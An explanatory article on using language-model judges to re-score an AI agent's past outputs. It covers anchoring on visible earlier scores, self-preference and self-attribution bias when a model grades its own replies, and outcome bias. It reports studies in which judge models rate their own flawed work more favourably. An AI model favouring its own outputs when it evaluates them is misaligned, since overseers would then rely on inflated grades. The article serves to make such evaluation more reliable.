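Re-scoring should start with a random share of all outputs, drawn without looking at the scores. First scores that were too high by chance are as likely to enter the sample as those that were too low, so an unchanged judge should give the sample about the same average as before. With 300 random replies and a random error of one point per score, the average change has a standard error of about 0.08, so a shift of 0.2 points would stand out. If only the top tenth of replies were re-scored, their average would fall by about 1.24 points even if nothing had changed.

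It is then worth adding a targeted share for the outputs whose errors would do the most harm, such as replies that the agent often retrieves as examples. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reserves a fixed quarter of each round's evaluations, 32 out of 128, for stored solutions. It draws these at random but favours those that rank highest, and it keeps every score. This matched or beat the best existing methods on the paper's benchmarks. Replies on which repeated scores disagree are also good candidates. Landesberg found that such disagreement was better than a narrow gap between the top scores at showing which cases needed a more reliable check, though choosing cases at random remained a strong alternative when little was at stake.

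Each re-scored output should be weighted by the inverse of its chance of being sampled, so that chance needs to be recorded. Suppose 9,500 of the shop's 10,000 replies passed the first time. The shop re-scores all 500 failures and a random 475 of the passes, which is one in 20. Now 200 of the failures pass and 10 of the sampled passes fail. Each sampled pass stands for 20 replies, so about 200 passes would have become failures if the shop had re-scored them all. The true pass rate has therefore not moved, although the raw counts look like a large improvement. If the judge hasn't changed, as many replies should move from pass to fail as from fail to pass, on average.

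The number of scores should be fixed in advance or determined by a stopping rule designed for repeated checks of the results. However an output is chosen, its quality should be reported from new scores. Hu and Tang tested this by scoring the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection. The average bias in the reported gain disappeared, and the typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 percentage points. The remaining error was still about as large as a typical gain, and detecting gains of a few points would have taken several hundred questions.

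## Showing the judge its earlier scores

Averaging several scores reduces random error only if the errors are at least partly independent. If the judge can see an output's earlier scores, it may partly copy them in its new score. The shop therefore has to decide whether to show the judge November's score of 8 before the judge re-scores the headphones reply in December.

The risk is anchoring, the pull of a number already seen on a new estimate. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune. After the wheel stopped at 10, people estimated that 25 percent of African countries belonged to the United Nations. After it stopped at 65, the estimate was 45 percent. Psychologists measure the strength of the pull with an index:

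anchoring index = (median estimate after high number − median estimate after low number) / (high number − low number)

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the number did. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36.

Language models show the effect too. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was above or below a given figure, and then asked for the quantity itself. The average anchoring index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for a very small Llama model, while people typically score 0.4 to 0.6. Whether a model is unsure seems to matter more than whether it is wrong. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models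 resisted the anchor when they were confidently wrong and followed it when they were unsure, even if they were right. A judge hesitating between a 6 and a 7 may be similarly unsure, and so susceptible to its earlier score.

### An experiment with invented prior scores

Estimating fjords is not the same as grading with a rubric. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested judges directly. They had GPT-5.2 write one competent but unexceptional answer to each of 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models then scored these fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance, under three conditions:

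- **No metadata:** the judge read the task, the answer and the rubric.
- **Revision note:** the prompt added that the answer was a revision.
- **Full metadata:** the prompt added the revision note, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score.

The prior score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, unrelated to the answer's quality, but the prompt presented it as a genuine earlier evaluation. Each model scored each answer 100 times per condition at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations (8 × 20 × 3 × 4 × 100), 185,271 produced a valid score.

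If the judges had ignored the metadata, their average scores would have been the same in all three conditions. The table gives the change from no metadata to full metadata:

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
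| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though for two of them the shift was tiny. The two increases in acceptance are within the margin of error. Being larger or more capable did not make a judge less susceptible. Scores shifted most for the two best-known commercial models and least for the middle-sized Llama. Claude's interval is wide because the effect varied a lot from task to task, and repeated runs don't make up for having only 20 tasks.

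Small shifts in score can matter a great deal near a threshold. Gemma's average score fell by only 0.07 points, but the share of answers it accepted fell by 5.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate fell by less, even though its average score fell almost four times as far. If the shop's agent reuses only replies that score 8 or more, the number of replies just above 8 will matter more than the average shift.

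The effect also depended on the task. Scores fell by about 0.3 points for factual questions, summaries and creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code review. The experiment doesn't show why, though code may give a judge more definite faults to look for. There were only five code-review tasks and the results were mixed across models, so this is too little evidence to assume that judges reviewing code are unaffected by seeing their earlier scores.

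Some of the fall may have occurred only because starting scores were high, since a 5 can only go down. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked separately at the 60 combinations of model and task that averaged between 3 and 4.5 without metadata. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23 points.

### The number or the label around it

Besides the prior score, the full metadata differed from the revision note by including an attempt number and using a different layout. A judge might mark an answer down because it is a fourth attempt, whatever the earlier score was. Separating these influences would have required a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score.

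A closer test of GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing answer shows that the prompt's wording had some effect even when no earlier score was shown. The average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with only the revision note and 4.36 with full metadata, so almost a third of the fall occurred with the note alone.

In the same test, the researchers tried prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 and examined the probabilities that GPT-4.1 assigned to the first digit of its own score. Without metadata, it gave "5" a probability of 93 percent and "4" 7 percent. With full metadata, the probability of "4" rose to nearly 100 percent, and the value of the prior score made almost no difference. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like response. In the wheel of fortune experiment, by contrast, a higher number led to a higher estimate.

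However, this pattern does not hold for every model and task. The smallest Llama model showed a weaker version of it, and the two larger ones barely reacted. GPT-4.1 behaved differently on a summarisation task, where each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27 points. At that rate, moving the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 would raise the new score by almost 0.8. The effect of an old score's value can therefore range from very small to large, depending on the task.

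All of the prior scores were below the acceptance threshold, because the experiment imitated a process in which accepted answers never return for revision. It therefore gives no direct evidence about the shop's 8, which might pull a new score upwards. It does suggest a risk in re-scoring only failures. A judge that sees the old failing score may mark the reply down again because of it, which would make a corrected reply look less improved than it is.

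### Stored decisions with human labels

The same paper includes a test closer to re-scoring an agent's past outputs. A company had used a small Llama model to classify marketing messages as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. Human reviewers had labelled 441 of these cases, and the model had been right on 219 and wrong on 222. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the stored cases again.

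GPT-4.1 judged the 222 errors again with and without the original wrong label in the prompt. It corrected 48 without the label and 25 with it. A revision note alone made no real difference, with 51 corrections. As before, the label came with an attempt number, so the whole effect can't be attributed to the label, but the complete metadata cut corrections almost in half.

The researchers invented a wrong prior label for each of the 219 correct cases. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. It switched to the invented label in 17 of the 167 cases that it had judged correctly without metadata.

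A real history would also contain correct labels. The researchers did not test the effect of showing those to the judge, but the figures suggest it could help. Without any history, GPT-4.1 was right on 167 + 48 = 215 of the 441 cases. If it were shown the actual original labels, it would correct only 25 errors, but it would still be more accurate overall if it confirmed at least 191 of the 219 correct labels. Showing the history could therefore raise a judge's overall accuracy while making it worse at finding past mistakes, which is usually the reason for re-scoring.

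### Remedies

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One told the judge to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score. The other warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. They tested both with GPT-4.1, on one summarisation task and on the labelled company data:

| Prompt | Change in summary score | Accuracy on correct cases, without → with wrong label | Errors corrected, without → with wrong label |
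|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.43 | 76.3% → 68.5% | 21.6% → 11.3% |
| Step-by-step analysis | −0.63 | 68.0% → 62.6% | 36.9% → 22.5% |
| Warning | −0.46 | 74.4% → 74.4% | 29.7% → 22.5% |

Step-by-step analysis increased the shift in the summary score. The warning stopped the score from following the prior score's value, but the overall drop remained. The warning worked better on the company data, where it prevented the loss of accuracy on correct cases, although seven of them still switched to the wrong label. It only reduced the loss of corrections.

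The failure of step-by-step analysis is consistent with the findings of Huang and colleagues. Models trained to reason before answering were the least prone to anchoring in their tests, but still showed a clear effect on 22 to 25 percent of the questions. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two such models, lowered its scores by 0.27 points as a judge. Leaving the old score out of the prompt is simpler than either remedy and adds no expense, but the shop has to check that the score doesn't reach the judge indirectly. If its program passes the judge a reply's whole log entry, that includes the "score" and "reason" fields.

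### When a scored example or a history helps

Including a score in the prompt can also help. A judge that sees one reply at a time has no obvious reference for whether a good reply should get a 7 or a 9, and a scored example can provide one.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested such examples with GPT-5.4 on 1,753 questions from a standard test of judges. Each question comes with four answers, one of which is the best. The judge scored every answer from 1 to 10, and its result counted as correct only if the best answer alone had the highest score. The scored example was an answer to a different question:

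| Example in the prompt | One score per answer | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With a single score per answer, every type of example helped slightly, though most of the gains were smaller than the margin of error of about two points. When eight scores were averaged, the examples no longer helped, presumably because averaging had already removed the noise that they reduced. A one-sentence criterion suited to the type of question helped more, raising accuracy to 74.7 percent with one score and 83.6 percent with eight.

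This test could not detect a shift that affects all scores equally. If an example lowers all four answers by a point, the best one still scores highest. But in a score history, the whole record would appear to drop on the day the shop added the example. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this kind of change while evaluating a financial advice assistant, when adding one example of a 4-point answer moved the scores of unrelated answers.

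Their experiments used reference answers to the same question the judge was grading. When the reference had a score between 1 and 4, three of the five judges tended to give the answer under review a similar score. A reference with full marks did not cause this clustering, and it gave among the best agreement with human scores. It still changed 35 to 49 percent of individual scores compared with no reference. The shop could reasonably use a model answer worth 10 out of 10, but it should keep that example fixed and treat the new prompt as a new version of the judge.

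Seeing past attempts can also make a judge more accurate. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) asked judges to predict which of two proposed changes to machine-learning code would improve a measured result. Late in a project, after at least three successful changes, judges without any history were right in 56.9 percent of the cases they decided. Accuracy rose to 70.8 percent with a full list of past attempts and their results, and to 83.5 percent with only the most similar attempts and their results. With the similar attempts but not their results, it was still 77.5 percent.

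This history recorded whether each change had worked when someone ran it, so it was evidence from outside the judge, whereas an earlier score from the same judge is only an opinion about the same text. In the shop example, the equivalent of this history would be a note that the returns department had refused similar headphones. That note would belong in the judge's prompt far more than the earlier score of 8 does.

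### How anchoring makes a history look consistent

Suppose the shop scores five replies twice. In one version the judge cannot see the first score. In the other it can, and its new score lands halfway between the first score and the one it would otherwise have given:

| Reply | First score | Second score, history hidden | Second score, history visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 |
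| C | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The judge's first and second scores differ by 1.6 points on average when the first scores are hidden and by 0.8 when they are visible. The difference halves because the judge moves its second score halfway toward the first when the first is visible, not because its judgment is steadier. A team that measured agreement with the first scores visible would think the judge twice as reliable as it is.

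The halfway figure is invented, but it matches a result for human examiners. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, cites a 1979 study by Murphy in which senior examiners re-marked 200 exam scripts. Their marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.74 when they could see the original marks and 5.51 when they could not.

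Language models can be reluctant to change an answer they have already given. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city and then answer again, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent when it could not. When it could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed it. The study used quiz questions rather than quality scores, but a judge that behaved the same way when shown its earlier scores would repeat them even when it was unsure.

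Anchoring also slows corrections. When the shop adds the returns policy, the headphones reply deserves a 2. A judge that moves only halfway from its last score toward 2 each round would give it 5, then 3.5, then 2.75. The record would show a gradual decline, although the reply was wrong from the start and the deciding information arrived all at once.

### Hide, reveal later or show throughout

The shop can hide the history, reveal it after the judge has scored, or show it from the start, as Park and Choi did with the judge of their sign-up page. None of the experiments above tested all three options on a language-model judge re-scoring stored outputs. The nearest parallel is Ofqual's study, in which 32 senior examiners re-marked exam scripts from three papers under several procedures. Ofqual estimated each script's true score by averaging many independent blind marks.

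A single blind re-mark came less close to the true score than a review with the original marks and comments visible. The most accurate procedure was to have two examiners mark blind and then settle their differences by discussion. This put 86 percent of marks within two points of the true score, compared with 74 percent for the original marks, but it was only five or six percentage points ahead of the review with marks visible. The comparison also favoured blind marking, because the blind marks were used in estimating the true score, yet the single blind re-mark still did worse than that review.

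A little algebra explains it. Let the first score and a fresh score have independent errors with a variance of 1, and let a be the weight that the judge gives to the visible first score. The new score is then

a × first score + (1 − a) × fresh score

and its error variance is a² + (1 − a)². With a = 0.5 this is 0.5, half the variance of a blind score, because the new score now combines two judgments. But the shop can get the same result by keeping the second score blind and averaging the two itself. It then has an accurate estimate and also knows how far the judge disagreed with itself. If it averages a first score with a second one that is already anchored, the variance is (1 + a²)/2, or 0.625, which is worse.

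The algebra leaves out the comments that examiners could read next to the marks. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, a study by the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, points out that examiners who know how and why a colleague gave a mark may agree with it because the comments are helpful or because the mark has influenced them. An earlier judge may likewise have spotted a fault that the new one misses. Revealing the history after a blind score is a way to recover such information:

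| Procedure | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the history | Scores stay separate, so the shop can average and compare them | The judge may miss a fault found earlier | Routine re-scoring |
| Score, then reveal | Keeps a blind score and allows a correction | Needs a second call, and the judge may overreact | Large disagreements |
| Show throughout | One call can use all earlier findings | Agreement looks too high and old errors persist | Reviewing a decision, not measuring the judge |

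In the second procedure, a judge that has just given a 4 might abandon it too readily when shown its earlier score of 8. With its own answer visible, Gemma switched answers 39 percent of the time after receiving contradictory advice. Kumaran and colleagues calculated that its confidence moved about twice as far as the stated accuracy of the advice justified.

The shop should therefore save the blind score before it reveals anything, and store the revised score separately. When it reveals the earlier judgment, it can leave out the number and share only the reasons and evidence, such as "the policy excludes opened headphones", then ask the current judge to check them against the policy. Only the blind scores should count towards estimates of the judge's consistency. The shop can identify them from the log's field for what the judge read, provided that field lists earlier scores and comments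 as well as the question, the reply and the policy.

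## Having a model judge its own outputs

If a shop uses one model both to answer customers and to grade those answers, the model is still judging its own writing even when the old scores are hidden. Two effects can then raise the grades. Self-preference is the tendency to favour text written by the judge itself or a similar model, and it can occur even when nothing in the prompt names the author. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same text more favourably when the conversation presents it as the judge's own.

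A steady self-preference adds about the same amount to the headphones reply's score in November and in December, so it cancels out when the shop compares the two. It skews the result when the shop compares its agent with another model or applies a fixed pass mark. Self-attribution bias depends on the layout of the prompt. If the agent grades its reply at the end of the customer's conversation in November, and the shop pastes that reply into a new prompt for grading in December, the score may fall only because the layout changed.

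### The same text in two places

Chat models read a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some from the assistant, which is the model itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, used this format to change who appeared to have written a text. They tested ten models with three layouts:

- **Baseline:** a new conversation, in which the user's message contains the output and asks for a rating.
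- **Previous turn:** the output stands in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model writes the output and rates it in a single response.

In one task, the models wrote patches for bugs in real software and rated each patch's correctness. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

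AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 with the patch in a previous turn and 0.89 with it in the same turn. The model therefore rated the wrong patch higher in about 1 in 100 pairs in the baseline and 8 to 11 in 100 under self-attribution.

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it would not have fallen if every patch had gained a point. Suppose two good replies score 9 and 7 and two bad ones score 6 and 3. Every good reply outscores every bad one, so AUROC is 1, and it stays at 1 if all four gain a point. If only the bad replies gain two points, they score 8 and 5, one of the four comparisons between a good and a bad reply is now wrong, and AUROC drops to 0.75. Khullar and colleagues saw this kind of change, since failing patches gained more than working ones. Changing the pass mark could correct a uniform inflation but not a wrong order.

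The bias was strongest when the model had actually written the text it was judging. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the layouts that presented the patches as Claude's own. A team that tests its judge only on outputs from other sources could therefore overestimate how accurately it judges its own work.

Explicitly naming the patch's author had little effect in this study. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt attributed the patch to the judge, to another model or to nobody. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concluded that such labels do bias judges. Ten models rated sets of story ideas from 1 to 7, and the label "your own selection" produced scores 0.43 points higher than "another language model", whoever had really made the selection.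 That difference is 7 percent of the scale's range, while half a point is 5 percent of the range in the first study, so the results are closer in size than the researchers' descriptions suggest. The task may also matter. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label added only 0.2 points to the overall score on a scale from 1 to 10, and it lowered the score for feasibility.

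Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security risk of code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Their tasks were short, and they changed the layout rather than waiting weeks between ratings. The wait should make little difference, because a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software puts it in the prompt.

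### Whether models favour their own answers because they are better

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of unsigned news summaries, one written by the model judging them and one by another model or a person. When two models judged the same pairs, the shares in which each chose its own summary added up to more than 1. They would have added up to exactly 1 if both models had used the same standard, so when the models disagreed, they tended to favour their own summaries.

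GPT-4 could also identify its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, self-preference rose roughly in proportion to recognition. They consider this evidence, but not proof, that models favour their own text because they recognise it. When the researchers swapped the names on the summaries for one of two sets of articles, both GPT models switched to whichever summary carried their name. Preferences did not clearly change on the other set or with Llama 2.

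However, a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted outside judgment of each answer from the judge's own score and counts only the difference as bias. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead used maths, factual and coding questions with known answers, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution to a maths problem, that solution was correct 96.6 percent of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, the model still chose it 86 percent of the time.

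Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 960 of 1,000 such pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 960. In the other 40, it chooses its own wrong answer 34 times. It is then correct in 960 of the 994 cases where it chooses its own answer, or 96.6 percent, but it misses 34 of the 40 mistakes that someone re-scoring old replies wants to find.

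Even the 34 may not be favouritism, since a model that cannot solve a problem is also badly placed to judge other people's solutions to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and calculated

self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

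On a test of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62 percent chance of being the better answer. It gave other models' wrong answers, which served as the control, a 43 percent chance, so its self-preference was 19 points. Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no self-preference, with figures of about 36 and 35 percent. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the apparent bias exceeded the control. In a rerun of the news-summary test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to pick their own weaker summaries than other models' weaker summaries.

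Most of the measured bias therefore reflected the difficulty of judging such questions, but about half of the tests still showed a statistically significant preference for the judge's own answers. Choosing a wrong answer does the same harm whether the cause is self-preference or difficulty. The control also weakens the case for having models reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that models chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this, but with the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped inconsistently and made Qwen models more self-preferring.

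Self-preference has not disappeared in newer models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then scored all eight unsigned answers to every question and ranked them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

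The answer is the same on both sides of the subtraction, so a good answer earns no credit for being good. All eight models had a positive bias, and on average they placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Four of the models show why the choice of measure matters:

| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Own score minus others' scores (0–5 scale) | Rivals ranked below its own answer |
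|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 ranked itself first almost every time, but the other judges usually ranked it first too. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but still ranked them near the top, which would be consistent with a strict grader that prefers its own work. Anyone who looked only at Terra's scores would conclude that it was hard on itself.

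Revealing the names reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text, such as style or format. Asking for a ranking without any scoring criteria did not reduce the bias. But the physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, so the other judges may have been the ones in error.

Chae and colleagues tested judges on material without such a style. Each model selected 20 of 200 ready-made one-sentence story ideas, and all ten models rated the unlabeled selections. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. The difference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each selection and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. A simple program could still identify the right model from its selections half the time, compared with one time in ten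 by chance. Together with the medical results, this suggests that self-preference depends more on how a text is written than on which ideas a model chooses. If so, it would be a real concern for customer emails, which are mostly wording.

### Whether a model writes and judges by the same criteria

Self-evaluation also assumes that a model applies the same standard of correctness when it writes a reply and when it grades one. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested this assumption on ten models, using 491 concepts and 12 kinds of test. In each test, a model had to produce something with a stated property and then, in a second prompt, judge whether it had that property. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer the new question. In another, Gemini 2.5 gave a soccer pitch's six-yard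 line as an example, listed its attributes and then said that the example did not have all of them.

To compare tests with different odds of agreement by luck, the researchers used

consistency = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This score is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.89 across the models when they had to give one valid example of a concept, but 0.60 when they had to list several. When the score is low, the judge may reject a sound reply or pass a faulty one because it applies a standard that the model didn't use when writing the reply.

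A high value shows that a model's writing and judging agree, but the answers can still be wrong. If the shop's agent treats opened headphones as returnable, it can write the wrong reply and approve it with perfect consistency. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) nonetheless starts from the intuition that increasing this agreement will also make a model more accurate.

Among the same ten models, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent ones repeated more physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after controlling for general medical knowledge. In their statistical model, a 0.1 increase in consistency was associated with about 12 percent higher odds of repeating a mistake.

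This is weak evidence that consistency does harm. It is a correlation across ten models, and within any one model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. Much of the correlation came from a single test, in which the model writes a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig also say that their measure does not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes, which could itself let more mistakes through. Still, the results weaken the case for trusting a model because it agrees with itself.

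### What "its own" means after an upgrade

Suppose the shop replaces its model on 1 December and has the new one re-score November's replies. The agent has kept its name, instructions and memory, but the old model wrote those replies, so re-scoring them is no longer self-evaluation.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran three agents on each of six models for ten cycles without a task. Szeider then had each model continue all 18 histories and give a "self-assessment", although another model had written most of them. The models rated the agent's conscious experience from 1 to 10, so the ratings don't measure the quality of the work or actual experience. They do show how much an inherited history can change a model's report about "itself". Grok 4 gave an average of 1.0 after its own histories and 9.3 after those of Claude Sonnet 4. The choice of judge mattered just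 as much, with some histories receiving scores from 1 to 9 depending on the model.

A successor model asked to rate "your earlier reply" is therefore rating another model's text under a misleading description. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that this framing has less effect when another model wrote the text, but the labels in Chae and colleagues' study had an effect regardless of the true author. A successor from the same developer may also share its predecessor's style. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, but that average includes each judge's own answers, so it cannot show how a judge ranks answers from other models in its family.

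Self-preference can also make an upgrade look better than it is. Suppose the new model's replies are half a point better, the new model is a point stricter as a judge, and each model adds half a point to its own replies:

| Judge | Old model's replies | New model's replies | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| New model | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

The old model finds no improvement and the new one finds twice the true amount. The average of the two, 0.5, is correct. The shop can also recover the self-preference by adding the two scores that the models gave themselves, subtracting the two that they gave each other, and halving the result:

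(6.5 + 6.0 − 6.5 − 5.0) / 2 = 0.5

The judges' severity and the models' quality cancel out. The average is exact only if the two models favour themselves equally. The medical results make that doubtful, so a third model is a useful check. All of this requires a score history that records which model wrote each reply and which model judged it.

### Fresh context, user message or another model

The easiest precaution is to start a new conversation, put the reply in the user's message and leave out any mention of who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues made the first two changes together in their baseline, so their experiment does not show whether one alone is enough. Asking for the rating as a follow-up in the original conversation can save money because the provider can reuse earlier computation, but that saving is usually gone by the time the shop re-scores a reply a month later.

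A model reviewing its own work can miss most of the errors even in a new conversation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review them. Reviews in a new conversation, which saw only the finished text, found 27 percent of the errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. The fresh reviews scored 28.6 percent, compared with 21.7 for second reviews in the original conversation. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1, too close to the fresh reviews' score to establish a difference. Song had first reported a clear advantage over single reviews too, but withdrew that claim after finding one set of records unverifiable.

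The new prompt must also contain the facts the judge needs. The original conversation may include the customer's order or the result of a database search, and a judge that sees only the final email cannot check it against them. The shop can copy these into the user's message without copying the agent's reasoning or its defence of the email.

Another model misses different errors and often differs in ability. In Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the same planted errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two fresh reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

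| Arrangement | What it reduces | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new conversation, reply in the user's message | Self-attribution bias | Self-preference and the model's own misunderstandings |
| Another model of at least equal ability | Self-preference and some blind spots | Mistakes that both models share, and the new judge's own tastes |
| Either model, with evidence such as the returns policy | Mistakes that the evidence exposes | Misread evidence and faults that it does not cover |

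A new judge can have strong preferences of its own. In the medical rankings, an answer twice as long as another tended to place 1.31 positions higher, an effect about as large as self-preference. Replacing the shop's judge with a rival model would not remove the preference for longer answers. It also would not catch the error in the headphones reply if the rival also treated opened headphones as returnable.

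## Judging an output after its result is known

Suppose the customer posts her opened headphones back to the shop and the warehouse refuses them. The refusal suggests that the agent's reply was wrong. The judge of 4 November did not have this evidence, so a later score that takes it into account should be more accurate. But results also depend on luck. If the courier had lost the parcel, the customer would have been just as unhappy, but the loss would not be evidence of whether the reply was right.

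Psychologists distinguish two mistakes people make when they look back. Outcome bias, which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied in 1988, is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff described in 1975, is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Suppose an agent tells a customer that a parcel will arrive on time, and the courier then loses it. A judge with hindsight bias might think the agent should have expected the loss, while one with outcome bias might admit that nobody could have expected it and still mark the reply down.

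### How much one failure should count

Suppose an agent exports a shop's sales records every night and can use either of two tools. Tool A has worked in 153 of its last 180 runs (85.0 percent) and tool B in 108 of 180 (60.0 percent). The agent picks A, and the export fails. A's record is now 153 out of 181, or 84.5 percent. A was the right choice before the failure and still is, so the score for choosing it should barely change.

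A single run of each tool is a poor guide to which is better. A would succeed and B fail in 34 percent of such trials (0.85 × 0.40), the reverse would happen in 9 percent (0.15 × 0.60), and the other 57 percent would be ties. Without the earlier records, the agent would need about 24 runs of each tool before the expected gap of 25 percentage points was twice its standard error.

This assumes that failures are independent. If a tool can break and stay broken, one failure is stronger evidence. Suppose there was a 1 in 100 chance that A had broken before the run, and a broken tool always fails. After the failure, the chance that A is broken is

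0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.15) = 0.063

A's chance of working next time is then 0.937 × 0.85, or about 80 percent, still well above B's 60 percent. Switching to B would make sense only if the chance of a breakdown before the run had been above about 6 percent.

### Lessons written from bad luck

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether language models overreact to failures like this one. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices, each with two tools that did the same job at the same cost. The better tool had worked in 80 to 93 percent of its recorded runs and the worse one in 50 to 70 percent. Each test had three steps:

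1. A script produced the log of a previous run, in which an agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. The experiment assigned the result, so it did not depend on which tool the agent had chosen.
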